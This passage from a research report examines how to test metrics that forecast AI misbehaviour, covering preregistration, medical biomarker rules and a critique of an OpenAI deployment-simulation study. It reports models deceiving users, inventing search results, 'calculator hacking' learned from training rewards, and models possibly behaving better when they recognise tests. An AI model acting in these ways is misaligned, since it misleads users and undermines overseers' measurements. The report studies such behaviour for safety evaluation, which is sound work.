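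The most dangerous outcomes may also be almost absent from the archive. When nearly every model scores zero, as many did on Apollo's hard tests, a metric has little variation to predict. The first model to behave differently may be more capable than any in the data, so the laboratory would be relying on the metric outside its tested range. Forecasts fixed before a model's release, such as those from OpenAI's deployment simulation, at least test the metric on the next model.

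## Writing the analysis plan when the results already exist

A laboratory that cannot wait for its next model can still fix its analysis before it compares a metric with old outcomes. The usual tool is a registered plan, or preregistration. Researchers write down their hypotheses, data and analysis, and deposit the document with a service that dates it and prevents later changes. Readers can then check whether the published analysis was the planned one. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever it finds. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, favour registered reports because reviewers who have not seen the results cannot prefer positive ones. (NLP is natural language processing, the study of computer systems that handle human language.)

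Such plans suit experiments that have not started. Researchers register a clinical trial, for example, before the first patient is treated. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) point out in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* that fields that mostly analyse existing data have no such obvious deadline. The misbehaviour rates in an archive may have been on the laboratory's servers for a year, so the date on a plan does not show what the researchers already knew when they wrote it.

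### What the researchers already know

Researchers can know a lot about the outcomes without opening the file. Suppose a researcher has seen a chart of the average misbehaviour rate for each of the five base models. She could pick a metric that matches those five averages without having seen the result of a single run. If the rates of two runs from the same model have a correlation of 0.7, as assumed earlier, her metric would have a correlation of about 0.8 with the sixty rates. The averages would not help her predict which runs of the same model misbehave most, so the correlation within base models is a safer test. But she may also have learned from papers or colleagues which datasets tend to produce misaligned models.

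One remedy is for the team to declare what it already knows about the results. The first question on a widely used registration form, reproduced by van Miltenburg and colleagues, is whether anyone has already collected data for the study. For an archive the answer is always yes, so the team should describe what each member has seen.

| What the team has seen | What a plan can still protect |
|---|---|
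| Stored answers that nobody has graded | The whole test |
| Training settings and metric scores, but no outcomes | The whole test, unless the settings suggest the outcomes |
| Published averages | Comparisons that the averages do not reveal |
| The outcome of every run | Very little, so the result is exploratory |

In the first two cases the prediction can be outcome-blinded, meaning that the researchers fix it before they see the outcomes, even though the outcomes or the answers behind them already exist. In the third, each researcher could write down a guess at the order of the sixty runs before getting access to the results. If the metric predicts the order no better than these guesses, it may add nothing to what the team already knew.

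A second remedy is to have another person hold the outcomes. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which the organisers gave participants survey data with the outcome columns shuffled. Participants could see how the answers were distributed and how many were missing, but not which predictors went with which outcomes. A laboratory could appoint a custodian to do the same. The team would write and debug its whole analysis on shuffled misbehaviour rates, and the custodian would then run it once on the real ones. The custodian should shuffle the rates across all sixty runs, because shuffling only within each base model would reveal the average rate for each of the five models.

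If someone else owns the archive, they can withhold the outcomes until they receive a registered plan. Hofman and colleagues allow researchers to examine the data before registering, as long as they do not look at relations between predictors and outcomes. This rule would allow counting crashed runs but not plotting a metric against misbehaviour.

The team should also freeze the metric's code, because a phrase such as "distance between activations at a middle layer" covers dozens of possible metrics. Hofman and colleagues suggest saving dated copies of the plan in the project's code repository. People can alter the dates in a repository they control, so an outside service gives better proof of when the plan was written. A laboratory that wants to keep its code secret can instead register a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file that changes if anyone edits the file. Rubin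 (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, describes a stricter proposal in which the plan includes code that analyses the data and evaluates the results automatically.

Researchers can sometimes get outcomes that nobody has seen from an archive. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest registering how people will evaluate a model's output, including how many judges the researchers will use and how they will sample the answers. A laboratory that has stored its models' answers but graded them only for general misbehaviour could register a new grading scheme for deception and then apply it, without training any new models. However, runs with high rates of general misbehaviour will probably have high rates of deception too.

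### Medicine's rule for stored tissue

Cancer researchers face a similar problem when they test whether a biomarker, such as a mutation in a tumour, predicts how patients will fare or which drug will help them, and they have worked out detailed rules for it. A new trial of a marker can be very slow. *Use of Archived Specimens in Evaluation of Prognostic and Predictive Biomarkers* (Simon, Paik and Hayes, 2009) describes two breast cancer trials that needed many thousands of patients and nearly a decade to produce their first results. But drug trials often store tissue, so researchers can measure a new marker years later in patients whose outcomes are on record.

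Simon and colleagues call this a "prospective–retrospective" study and accept it as strong evidence under four conditions:

1. **Enough representative samples.** The study needs adequate statistical power, and the patients with usable tissue must resemble the rest of the trial. As a rough guide, the researchers should have samples from at least two-thirds of the patients.
2. **A validated assay.** The laboratory must show that its test gives nearly the same results on stored tissue as on fresh tissue. The staff who run it must not know the patients' treatments or outcomes.
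3. **A complete plan, written before the assays.** The plan should cover a single test, with its formula, weights and cut-off already fixed. The idea for the marker must come from evidence outside the trial.
4. **Confirmation.** Researchers must find the same result in samples from at least one other, similar trial.

*Group testing can improve the cost-efficiency of prospective-retrospective biomarker studies* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the design as common. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) reproduces the four conditions in its guideline materials for doctors.

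Simon and colleagues also sort marker studies into four categories and assign each a level of evidence from I, the strongest, to V. The last column of the table lists suggestions for the nearest equivalent in training runs.

| Category | Study | Level of evidence | Equivalent for runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A new trial designed to test the marker | I, without confirmation | New runs designed to test a fixed metric |
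| B | Stored samples from a trial with another purpose, and a plan written before the assays | II alone; I with at least one consistent confirmation | The full archive of a planned experiment, with the metric fixed before anyone computes it |
| C | Stored samples from a registry of patients under ordinary care | III alone; II with two or more consistent confirmations | Records of a laboratory's routine training |
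| D | Samples that happen to be available | IV or V | Whatever models researchers can download |

Most published marker studies belong to category D, which Simon and colleagues consider too weak to show that a marker is medically useful. *Statistical challenges in the development and evaluation of marker-based clinical tests* (McShane, 2012) explains why the "convenience" samples in these studies mislead. The patients vary widely, the records may be unreliable, and researchers often test several markers, outcomes and subgroups until a result is statistically significant.

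Confirming a result in a second archive raises the level of evidence because many teams may test markers on the same samples, even if each team plans its analysis carefully. Suppose fifty teams each register a plan to test a different useless marker, unrelated to the others, on tissue from one trial. The chance that at least one gets a p-value below 0.05 is 92%, the same as if a single team had tested all fifty. If a marker must also be significant in the same direction in an independent trial, a useless one has a 0.05 × 0.025, or 0.125%, chance of passing both tests. The chance that at least one of the fifty passes both is about 6%.

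### A marker that held up and one that did not

The standard example of success is KRAS, a gene that is mutated in some colorectal tumours. Randomised trials had shown that the drugs cetuximab and panitumumab gave patients with advanced colorectal cancer a small average benefit. Early studies then suggested that the drugs worked only in patients whose tumours had the normal form of the gene. Researchers checked this by testing stored tissue from large randomised trials and found the same pattern. Simon and colleagues grade the result as level I evidence. Doctors could therefore stop giving the drugs to patients who would not benefit, without waiting for a new trial.

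Topoisomerase I, or Top1, looked almost as promising. The chemotherapy drug irinotecan works by blocking this enzyme, so tumours that contain a lot of it might respond better. *Biomarker-Guided Repurposing of Chemotherapeutic Drugs for Cancer Therapy* (Stenvang, Kümler and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of this idea on 1,313 stored samples, from 81% of the patients in the British FOCUS trial. Patients with moderate or high levels of Top1 went longer without their cancer progressing if their treatment included irinotecan, while those with low levels got no extra benefit from it. The p-value for this difference in benefit was 0.001.

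Researchers then applied the same methods to 545 samples from another trial, CAIRO, and did not find the association. The original idea may have been wrong, or the measurements may have been unreliable. Staff judged by eye how strongly each sample was stained, and Stenvang and colleagues knew of no validation of the antibody used. They say both studies met the requirements for stored tissue, but the lack of validation puts the second condition in doubt. Without the requirement for a second archive, a p-value of 0.001 from more than a thousand patients might have been enough to change treatment.

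### From tumour samples to training runs

Each condition has a counterpart for an archive of runs.

| Condition for tissue | Condition for runs |
|---|---|
| Samples from at least two-thirds of patients, typical of the trial | Saved models from at least two-thirds of all runs started, including those that crashed |
| A validated assay, run without knowledge of the outcomes | Code that gives the same score on a saved checkpoint as during training, run by someone who cannot see the misbehaviour rates |
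| A written plan for one fully defined test | One formula, with its layer, checkpoint, test questions and cut-off |
| Confirmation in samples from another trial | Confirmation in an archive built from other base models, with the same code and outcome |

Two-thirds of the sixty-run archive would be forty runs, but having that many is not enough by itself. If the laboratory had deleted all twelve runs of model E, it would still have 48 runs, or 80% of the archive, and could learn nothing about model E from them.

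If a metric takes a lot of computation, the laboratory can score only some of the runs. Zhang and colleagues describe designs in which researchers measure a marker in every patient with a rare outcome and in a random share of the others, then adjust for the difference in sampling. In such a design, the custodian would have to choose the runs, because the choice depends on the outcomes. The selection could also reveal the outcomes, so the custodian should not tell the team which runs were selected for misbehavior.

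The comparison with medicine has limits. Patients in a trial are mostly unrelated, so 1,313 samples contain a lot of information, whereas sixty runs from five base models may contain only as much as about nine independent runs. Repeated testing of tissue is also limited because the tissue runs out and each assay costs money, but a saved model can be scored thousands of times, perhaps without leaving any record. A laboratory therefore needs access logs or a custodian to show that it wrote the plan before scoring the models.

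Models also change faster than tumours. KRAS testing remains useful because colorectal cancers change little from year to year. A metric confirmed in two archives of older models may fail on a model with a new design, so its level of evidence should drop as models change.

Outcomes are also harder to define, because a misbehaviour rate depends on the grader in a way that a patient's death does not. Medicine has had a similar problem with measurements of PD-L1, a protein used to select patients for immunotherapy. *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma* (Novacescu, Musta and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of four PD-L1 tests on 335 tumour samples. Three of the tests had correlations above 0.9 with one another for staining of tumour cells. Yet when researchers applied each test's own scoring rules, none of the other three agreed well enough with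 the reference test on which patients counted as positive. Two graders of AI behaviour could likewise produce closely correlated scores but disagree about which runs are unsafe.

Medicine distinguishes prognostic markers, which predict how patients will fare, from predictive markers, which identify who will benefit from a particular treatment. A metric that forecasts misbehaviour is prognostic. A laboratory that wants to know which models would benefit from extra safety training needs a predictive metric, and must compare results with and without that training. According to Novacescu and colleagues, detecting a difference in benefit between groups of patients takes about four times as many patients as detecting a treatment effect of the same size. A laboratory has a large advantage over a doctor here, because it can copy a checkpoint and train one copy with the extra training and one without.

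### The debate in machine learning

Van Miltenburg and colleagues searched the main archive of NLP research and found only four papers that mentioned preregistration. They proposed lists of questions for researchers to answer in advance, covering the hypotheses, data split, settings and error analysis. They acknowledged that many good ideas come from looking at data, and suggested testing such findings in a preregistered study on newly collected data.

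Søgaard and colleagues replied with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who supports registration, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart objects that researchers using existing data can look at the data before registering. He imagines Hippocrates examining ten soldiers to test two hypotheses, seeing that only one fits, and registering that one. Zeny answers that researchers should register before they collect data. Socart says that this would allow only one registered study per dataset, and few NLP papers introduce new datasets. Zeny welcomes the pressure to build new ones, since the whole field can overfit to a familiar benchmark.

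Socart's point is stronger for training runs, because new data from them can cost far more than a new set of test questions. A custodian lets several teams register plans for the same archive before any of them sees the outcomes. Someone must then count the plans and correct the results for how many there are.

Socart also argues that negative results are harder to establish than positive ones, because one success is enough to show that a method can work, even after earlier failures. Zeny concedes that registration would not change this. But a laboratory usually needs to know only whether a particular version of a metric is reliable enough to use on its next runs, and a registered failure on suitable held-out runs is useful evidence about that. Another worry is that researchers who have publicly committed to a hypothesis may become more determined to defend it.

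Søgaard and colleagues conclude that the field should require registration only for confirmatory research where mistakes could have very serious consequences, such as in medical or legal applications. They argue that errors in most NLP research waste computing and working hours, but that others soon correct them. By this standard, a laboratory could search its archive freely for promising metrics but should register the test of any metric it might use to justify skipping other safety checks.

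Hofman and colleagues propose a more practical two-stage scheme. Before training any predictor, researchers register the question, the outcome, the data split, the measure of success and the baselines. After developing the predictor, but before testing it, they register its final form, any changes to the first plan, and whether they have already used the test data. In the sixty-run archive, the laboratory would complete the first stage before developing a metric on models A to D, and the second before testing it on model E.

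The first stage matters because researchers can make a problem look easy by redefining it. Hofman and colleagues give an example from predicting reposts on social media. Predictions of whether a message would get at least ten reposts were close to 100% accurate, because very few messages get that many. Predictions of the number of reposts explained only about 35% of the variation. A safety metric could look accurate for the same reason. If only three of sixty runs counted as dangerous, calling every run safe would be 95% accurate.

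### Whether a sound analysis needs a plan

In *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, Rubin (2020) argues that readers need good reasons for the reported analysis, access to the data and code, and results from reasonable alternative analyses, but do not need to know what the researchers originally planned. On this view, if researchers planned one test and reported another, readers should ask whether the reported test is a good one.

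Rubin applies this to forking paths through conditional inference, which treats the analysis that researchers ran as fixed. In the earlier example, the researchers chose to test a useless metric on the code runs after seeing a plot, which raised the error rate to 9.75%. On Rubin's view, they can instead define the p-value over endless imagined repetitions in which they always test the code runs. The error rate is then 5%, and no correction is necessary.

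*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (Rubin, 2026) extends the argument to results that researchers leave out. Suppose they test twenty true null hypotheses and report only the thirteenth, which is significant. The chance of at least one false alarm among twenty independent tests is 64%. Rubin argues that this figure applies to the claim that at least one of the twenty null hypotheses is false. The error rate for a claim about the thirteenth alone is still 5%, however many other tests the researchers ran.

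This is correct for each test on its own, but readers see only the tests that researchers choose to report. If a laboratory tests fifty useless metrics, each with a 5% error rate, two or three will be significant on average. If it reports only those, every metric it reports is useless. Rubin accepts that selective reporting can mislead. In his 2020 paper, he compares it to taking a hundred pregnancy tests and reporting the only positive one, and in his 2026 paper, he concedes that hiding null results may bias the broader conclusions.

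Rubin's preferred remedy is openness. If researchers studying jelly beans and acne report a link only for green jelly beans, anyone with the data can see that they also recorded nineteen other colours. An archive of runs, however, does not list the metrics that researchers computed and rejected. Laboratories may also be unwilling to publish their models. Openness is therefore a weaker substitute for a plan here than in Rubin's example, unless the laboratory also publishes a complete log of its attempts.

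Statisticians have developed a more direct answer, called selective inference. Bi, Markovic and colleagues (2017), in *Inferactive data analysis*, also condition on what happened, but include what the analyst saw before choosing the test. The p-value becomes the probability of a result at least as extreme as the reported one among datasets that would have given the analyst the same information:

p = Pr(result at least this extreme | what the analyst saw)

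Suppose the researchers chose the code runs knowing only that the metric looked better there than on the text runs, and the ordinary p-value for the code runs is 0.03. The corrected p-value is 1 − 0.97², or 0.059. If they had also seen that the p-value for the text runs was 0.40, they would have chosen the code runs only if the p-value there was below 0.40. For a useless metric, that p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.40, so the corrected value is 0.03/0.40, or 0.075. If the p-value for the text runs had been 0.05, the corrected value would be 0.03/0.05, or 0.60.

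Both sides cite an example by the statistician David Cox, in which someone learns which of two distributions produced a measurement. The distributions have the same average but different spreads, and it makes sense to use the spread of the one that applies. Bi and colleagues point out that the person in Cox's example was told which distribution it was, whereas a data analyst chooses to look at the data. The more the analyst has seen, the less evidence remains for the test, which generally makes real effects harder to detect. A laboratory can avoid this loss by keeping the outcomes hidden until the plan is complete.

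### What happens to plans in practice

The evidence that registration improves research is encouraging but limited. Rubin accepts that it leads researchers to report more null results, especially through registered reports, although he thinks these are weak evidence that a hypothesis is false. Null results would still be useful for safety metrics, because correcting for selection requires knowing how many metrics failed. Søgaard and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Strømland in which greater reliance on registration improved estimates of effect sizes. But they also cite a 2020 study by Bakker and colleagues, which found that registered plans left plenty of room for p-hacking, and another study that was too small to determine whether registration increases trust in research.

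In the early work on emergent misalignment described near the start of this report, the misalignment rate was much lower on questions fixed in advance than on questions picked afterwards. The two sets of questions also differed in content, so when they were chosen may not explain the whole difference.

Plans are often incomplete. Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students in machine learning use their scheme to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Each session lasted only 90 minutes. The researchers reminded several students to make their plans specific, but some students still faced choices they had not planned for, such as how to rescale the predictors or average the scores. One student came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered one because of the plan.

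When asked what they would do if the test result was disappointing, three of the six participants described going back to the test data to improve the model. Two thought they should be able to keep updating the registration as they went. Five nevertheless saw benefits in the scheme. The study is too small to show how often researchers depart from plans, but it suggests that a registration form alone will not prevent adaptive reuse of the test data. Experienced teams change plans too. OpenAI's registered forecast for deployed models, for example, has amendments.

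One of the main defences of registration is that a plan lets outsiders judge how severe a test was, meaning how likely the hypothesis was to fail it if false. Rubin (2025) argues that this defence fails if researchers may depart from the plan whenever the data seem to call for it. Other data would have prompted other departures, so nobody can calculate the error rate of the whole procedure.

The laboratory can reduce this problem by including rules in the plan for changes it can foresee. For example, the plan could exclude any run in which more than half of the answers are incoherent, and use a rank correlation if one run has an extreme score. A program can reapply these rules each time it shuffles the outcomes, so the p-value accounts for them. For other changes, the laboratory should record the date, the reason and whether anyone had seen the outcomes, and report the planned analysis alongside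 the new one.

A registered plan can contain a mistake. If the laboratory had registered the simple shuffling test for its sixty runs, it would have wrongly treated runs from the same base model as independent. It should then publish the planned result but rely on an analysis that accounts for the five base models.

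## A registered forecast of misbehaviour in deployed models

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI researchers' forecast of how often a new ChatGPT model, GPT-5.4, would misbehave in public use. It also retrospectively analyses three earlier releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Unlike Apollo's check of its precursor tests, the study included predictions that the researchers fixed before looking at the results, although they had to correct the registered analysis after seeing the outcomes.

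### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and have a language model grade the replies. The share that it marks as bad is the forecast.
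5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model.

The GPT-5.4 forecast covered twenty categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. All were rare, occurring at rates of 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies after release. The researchers measured these rates on about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each earlier model. They used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data, and excluded business customers and conversations with attached files.

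Real conversations have the advantage of not looking like tests. When asked to tell evaluations from ordinary use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For six groups of conventional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would make the forecast too low.

The method provides little information about very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

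### Three hypotheses and two baselines

The team registered three hypotheses:

- **H1, the primary hypothesis:** The simulation forecasts GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming that each rate will stay the same as for GPT-5.2.
- **H2:** The simulation forecasts them better than Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.
- **H3:** No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in more than about 0.003% of replies.

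Challenging Prompts gives a failure rate on hard cases. To forecast the failure rate in ordinary use from it, Williams and colleagues fitted a straight line for each category between the logarithms of the two rates. Each line had only three points, one for each earlier model. The test covers nine categories, all disallowed content.

For H1 and H2, the score was the binomial negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed count is if the forecast is right:

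loss = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies and K is the number the grader marked as bad. A lower loss is better, and forecasting the true rate gives the lowest loss on average.

When a forecast misses the true rate by a given factor, the loss is larger for more common behaviours. Forecasting half the true rate produces a hundred times as much loss at 300 per 100,000 as at 3 per 100,000. The researchers say they care most about errors that are large relative to the true rate, but chose this score because it suits statistical testing. Three of the twenty categories therefore largely determined the result for H1. The simulation's total loss was 65 hundred-thousandths higher than the loss from assuming no change. Fabricated facts added 100 to this difference and "calculator hacking" (explained below) added 57, while lying about tools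 subtracted 97.

The team tested H1 and H2 with a sign-flip test. If two forecasting methods are equally good, the difference in loss for each category is as likely to favour one as the other. The test tries every combination of signs and counts how many give the simulation an average advantage at least as large as the one observed. Nine categories have 512 combinations, so a p-value of 0.047 means that 24 of them gave an advantage at least that large.

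This analysis treats the categories as independent, but all of them came from one model, one simulation pipeline and the same two weeks of use. If the pipeline tends to err in the same direction in several categories, the p-values are unreliable, much as they were for runs that share a base model.

### What changed between March and the final analysis

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026 and say this was before the release. However, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*, reported the launch on 5 March. The measurement window also implies that date, since it was to open seven days after release and ran from 12 to 26 March. The discrepancy matters little, because the forecasts were still registered six days before the window opened, when nobody could have seen its outcomes.

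After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic, which changed the forecasts. It registered the new forecasts on 20 April and did not change the hypotheses, categories, measurement window or tests. The researchers report that none of them looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The April forecasts were therefore outcome-blinded but not prospective, because the window had closed almost four weeks earlier. The model had also been in public use for more than six weeks, so the team could have learned something about its behaviour elsewhere.

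After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes, each of which had made the simulation look better by comparison. An error in their code had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse than they should have been. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look less accurate.

| Stage | H1: categories where the simulation had the lower loss | H1 p-value | H2: categories where the simulation had the lower loss | H2 p-value |
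|---|---|---|---|---|
| First registration, 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| New pipeline, registered 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Errors corrected after 21 April | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

H1 had no support at any stage. Its p-value changed from 0.20 to 0.66 only because the baseline rate for fabricated facts had been miscopied as 74 instead of 268. The observed rate was 322, so the simulation's forecast of 127 looked much better than assuming no change from 74, but much worse than assuming no change from 268.

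For H2, Williams and colleagues say that readers should not treat the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmatory, because they recalculated the baseline after seeing the outcomes. The corrections counted against their own method, so there is little reason to suspect they were looking for a good result. But someone who knows the outcomes may search harder for some errors than for others, and the p-value does not account for that. Readers cannot use the blinded p-value of 0.006 instead, because it came from a comparison with a faulty baseline. A Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses would also lower the significance threshold to 0.025, and the final p-value is above that.

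Challenging Prompts was also a weak baseline. GPT-5.4 made no errors on the baseline's prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4. Across the nine categories, assuming no change would have achieved about 95% of the simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts.

The paper describes this history in an appendix. The public announcement, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered and does not mention the April change.

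### Predicting which rates would rise

In the study's descriptive results, the simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Challenging Prompts was correct in 7 of the 13. The table separates the retrospective cases from the blinded ones.

| Model | Simulation, all changes | Challenging Prompts, all changes | Simulation, changes of at least 1.5 times | Challenging Prompts, changes of at least 1.5 times |
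|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (retrospective) | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-5.2 (retrospective) | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5.4 (outcome-blinded) | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Total | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

The paper does not list the cut at 1.5 among its registered hypotheses, scoring rules and tests, and Williams and colleagues call their comparisons by factor descriptive. The exact cut does not seem to matter much. With a cut of 2, the simulation would have been right in 8 of 8 cases and Challenging Prompts in 5 of 8.

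The treatment of ties matters more. No model up to GPT-5.4 failed any of the challenging prompts about extremism, so that test predicted no change in extremism each time. The researchers counted all three ties as wrong. Without them, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 of 10 correct predictions against 7 of 10 for the challenging prompts.

Only one of the two methods was right on eight of the 27 changes, and the simulation was right on six of those eight. If both methods were equally likely to be the right one, the simulation would be right on six or more of the eight 14% of the time. On the blinded forecast alone, the methods tied.

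The simulated and observed rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and model. This mostly shows that common kinds of misbehaviour stay common and rare ones stay rare. For GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change.

The figures OpenAI published at the launch were a worse guide to whether rates would rise or fall. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, gives simulated rates for eleven kinds of disallowed content and concludes that very significant increases were unlikely. Only four of the eleven rates later moved in the direction the card's figures suggested. For replies that encourage emotional dependence on the model, the card's figures imply a fall from 16 to 10 per 100,000, but the rate measured in use rose from 13 to 32.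 This comparison is rough, because the card's figures exclude OpenAI's other safeguards, such as filters, and the team later improved the simulation.

### Why assuming no change was hard to beat

Nine of the twenty rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a forecast of no change was certain to be within that factor for those nine. According to OpenAI, the simulation's median error was also a factor of 1.5, so it could easily be less accurate than the no-change forecast when a rate had changed little.

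The baseline also uses rates measured in real use, whereas the simulation has biases. For GPT-5.2, whose real rate OpenAI already knew, the simulated rate of harassment was 37.6 per 100,000 and the real rate was 56.0. The simulation forecast a rate of 36.5 for GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 63.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the simulated change, 36.5/37.6, would have given a much better forecast of 54. The same adjustment would have worsened the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing, so OpenAI would need to test it on a later release.

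Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on the categories that changed most, where accuracy mattered most. It was closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This split favours the simulation, because the no-change forecast must be off by at least a factor of 1.5 for each of those 11 categories. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

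A laboratory can tell when the simulation forecasts a large change. By the paper's rounded figures, the simulation's forecasts for eight categories differed from GPT-5.2's real rates by a factor of at least 1.5. For four of the eight, the forecast was more accurate than assuming no change. On this evidence, a forecast of a large change was a reason to investigate, but not a better estimate than the old rate.

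### The largest miss and the sources of error

The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. It apparently does this because training rewarded it for searching. The observed rate for GPT-5.2 was 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies, and the simulation forecast a fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4. The rate instead rose to 35.2, about three times the GPT-5.2 rate and 21 times the forecast.

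The researchers traced errors like this by running a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations that people had started with GPT-5.4 itself. This let them separate two sources of error:

- **The environment:** The second simulation uses the right model and the right conversations, so any difference from the real rate must come from how the simulation runs the model and its tools.
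- **The conversations:** The two simulations differ only in where the conversations came from, so any difference between them shows the effect of replaying conversations with an older model.

The two errors multiply, so they can partly cancel. If the environment divides the estimated rate by four and the old conversations double it, the forecast is half the true rate.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model through different software from what serves ChatGPT users, and say they have since fixed this. This is encouraging because a laboratory can repair its software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. It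 can also measure this kind of error before a release by simulating a model already in use.

The choice of conversations still matters, because misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week while one model was in use than from one model to the next. The team had sampled from long periods and now thinks the most recent conversations might work better. However, OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those periods, so the variation may not come from users.

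Agents that use tools are harder to test. A coding agent may take hundreds of actions that depend on files and websites as they were at the time, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm being forecast. The researchers instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this imitator the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. They then had a third model compare real and simulated sessions. It picked the simulated session as the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them. Random guessing would give 50%. The team had spent eight rounds improving the prompts for both the imitator and the detector, so the result may somewhat overstate how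 realistic the simulations are. Even realistic simulations can give the wrong misbehaviour rate.

Only another forecast can show whether the repairs worked. OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-5.5, this time on conversations with GPT-5.4.

### What one detected behaviour proves

H3 concerned misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. Its threshold of 0.003% was calculated by assuming that the audit will notice any new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. The team allowed for up to ten new behaviours and wanted at most a 5% chance that any common enough to matter would appear fewer than ten times. This limits the chance for each behaviour to 0.5%, which requires it to appear about twenty times on average. Twenty cases in 700,000 replies is about 0.003%.

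The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations, which is consistent with H3. But it could also have found nothing because it is bad at noticing new behaviours, so the result supports H3 only to the extent that the audit can detect them.

The only direct evidence for that assumption is retrospective. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before release. The method can therefore elicit a new behaviour that is absent from the old conversations, and the audit can recognise at least one such behaviour. But one success in one attempt does not establish how often the audit succeeds, since it is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 5%.

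The case was also favourable. According to OpenAI, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, and a rarer behaviour would have been harder to find. The researchers already knew about it when they ran the test, and it was the only new misalignment they knew of in these releases. If the audit missed a behaviour that nobody else noticed either, it would not be counted as a failure. The researchers call the result "limited positive evidence", which seems right.

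A laboratory could get a better estimate by training models to have various unusual habits, some of them rare, and asking auditors who don't know the habits to find them. It should also count false alarms, since an audit that flags hundreds of harmless patterns would be of little use before a release.

Finding a behaviour is also easier than estimating how common it is. The method would have detected calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, but its estimate of how often the same behaviour occurred in GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21.

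### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers cannot replay private ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations from volunteers who received free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share what they wrote. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

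The WildChat rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for rates from recent private conversations. Using them to pick which of two models misbehaved less in a given category gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The rates are useful for a first look at a model but too unreliable for choosing between two similar ones.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Much of this again reflects how common each category is. Ranking the five models within each category gave an average rank correlation of 0.57, so WildChat also contains some information about differences between models. Testing on WildChat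 also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one.

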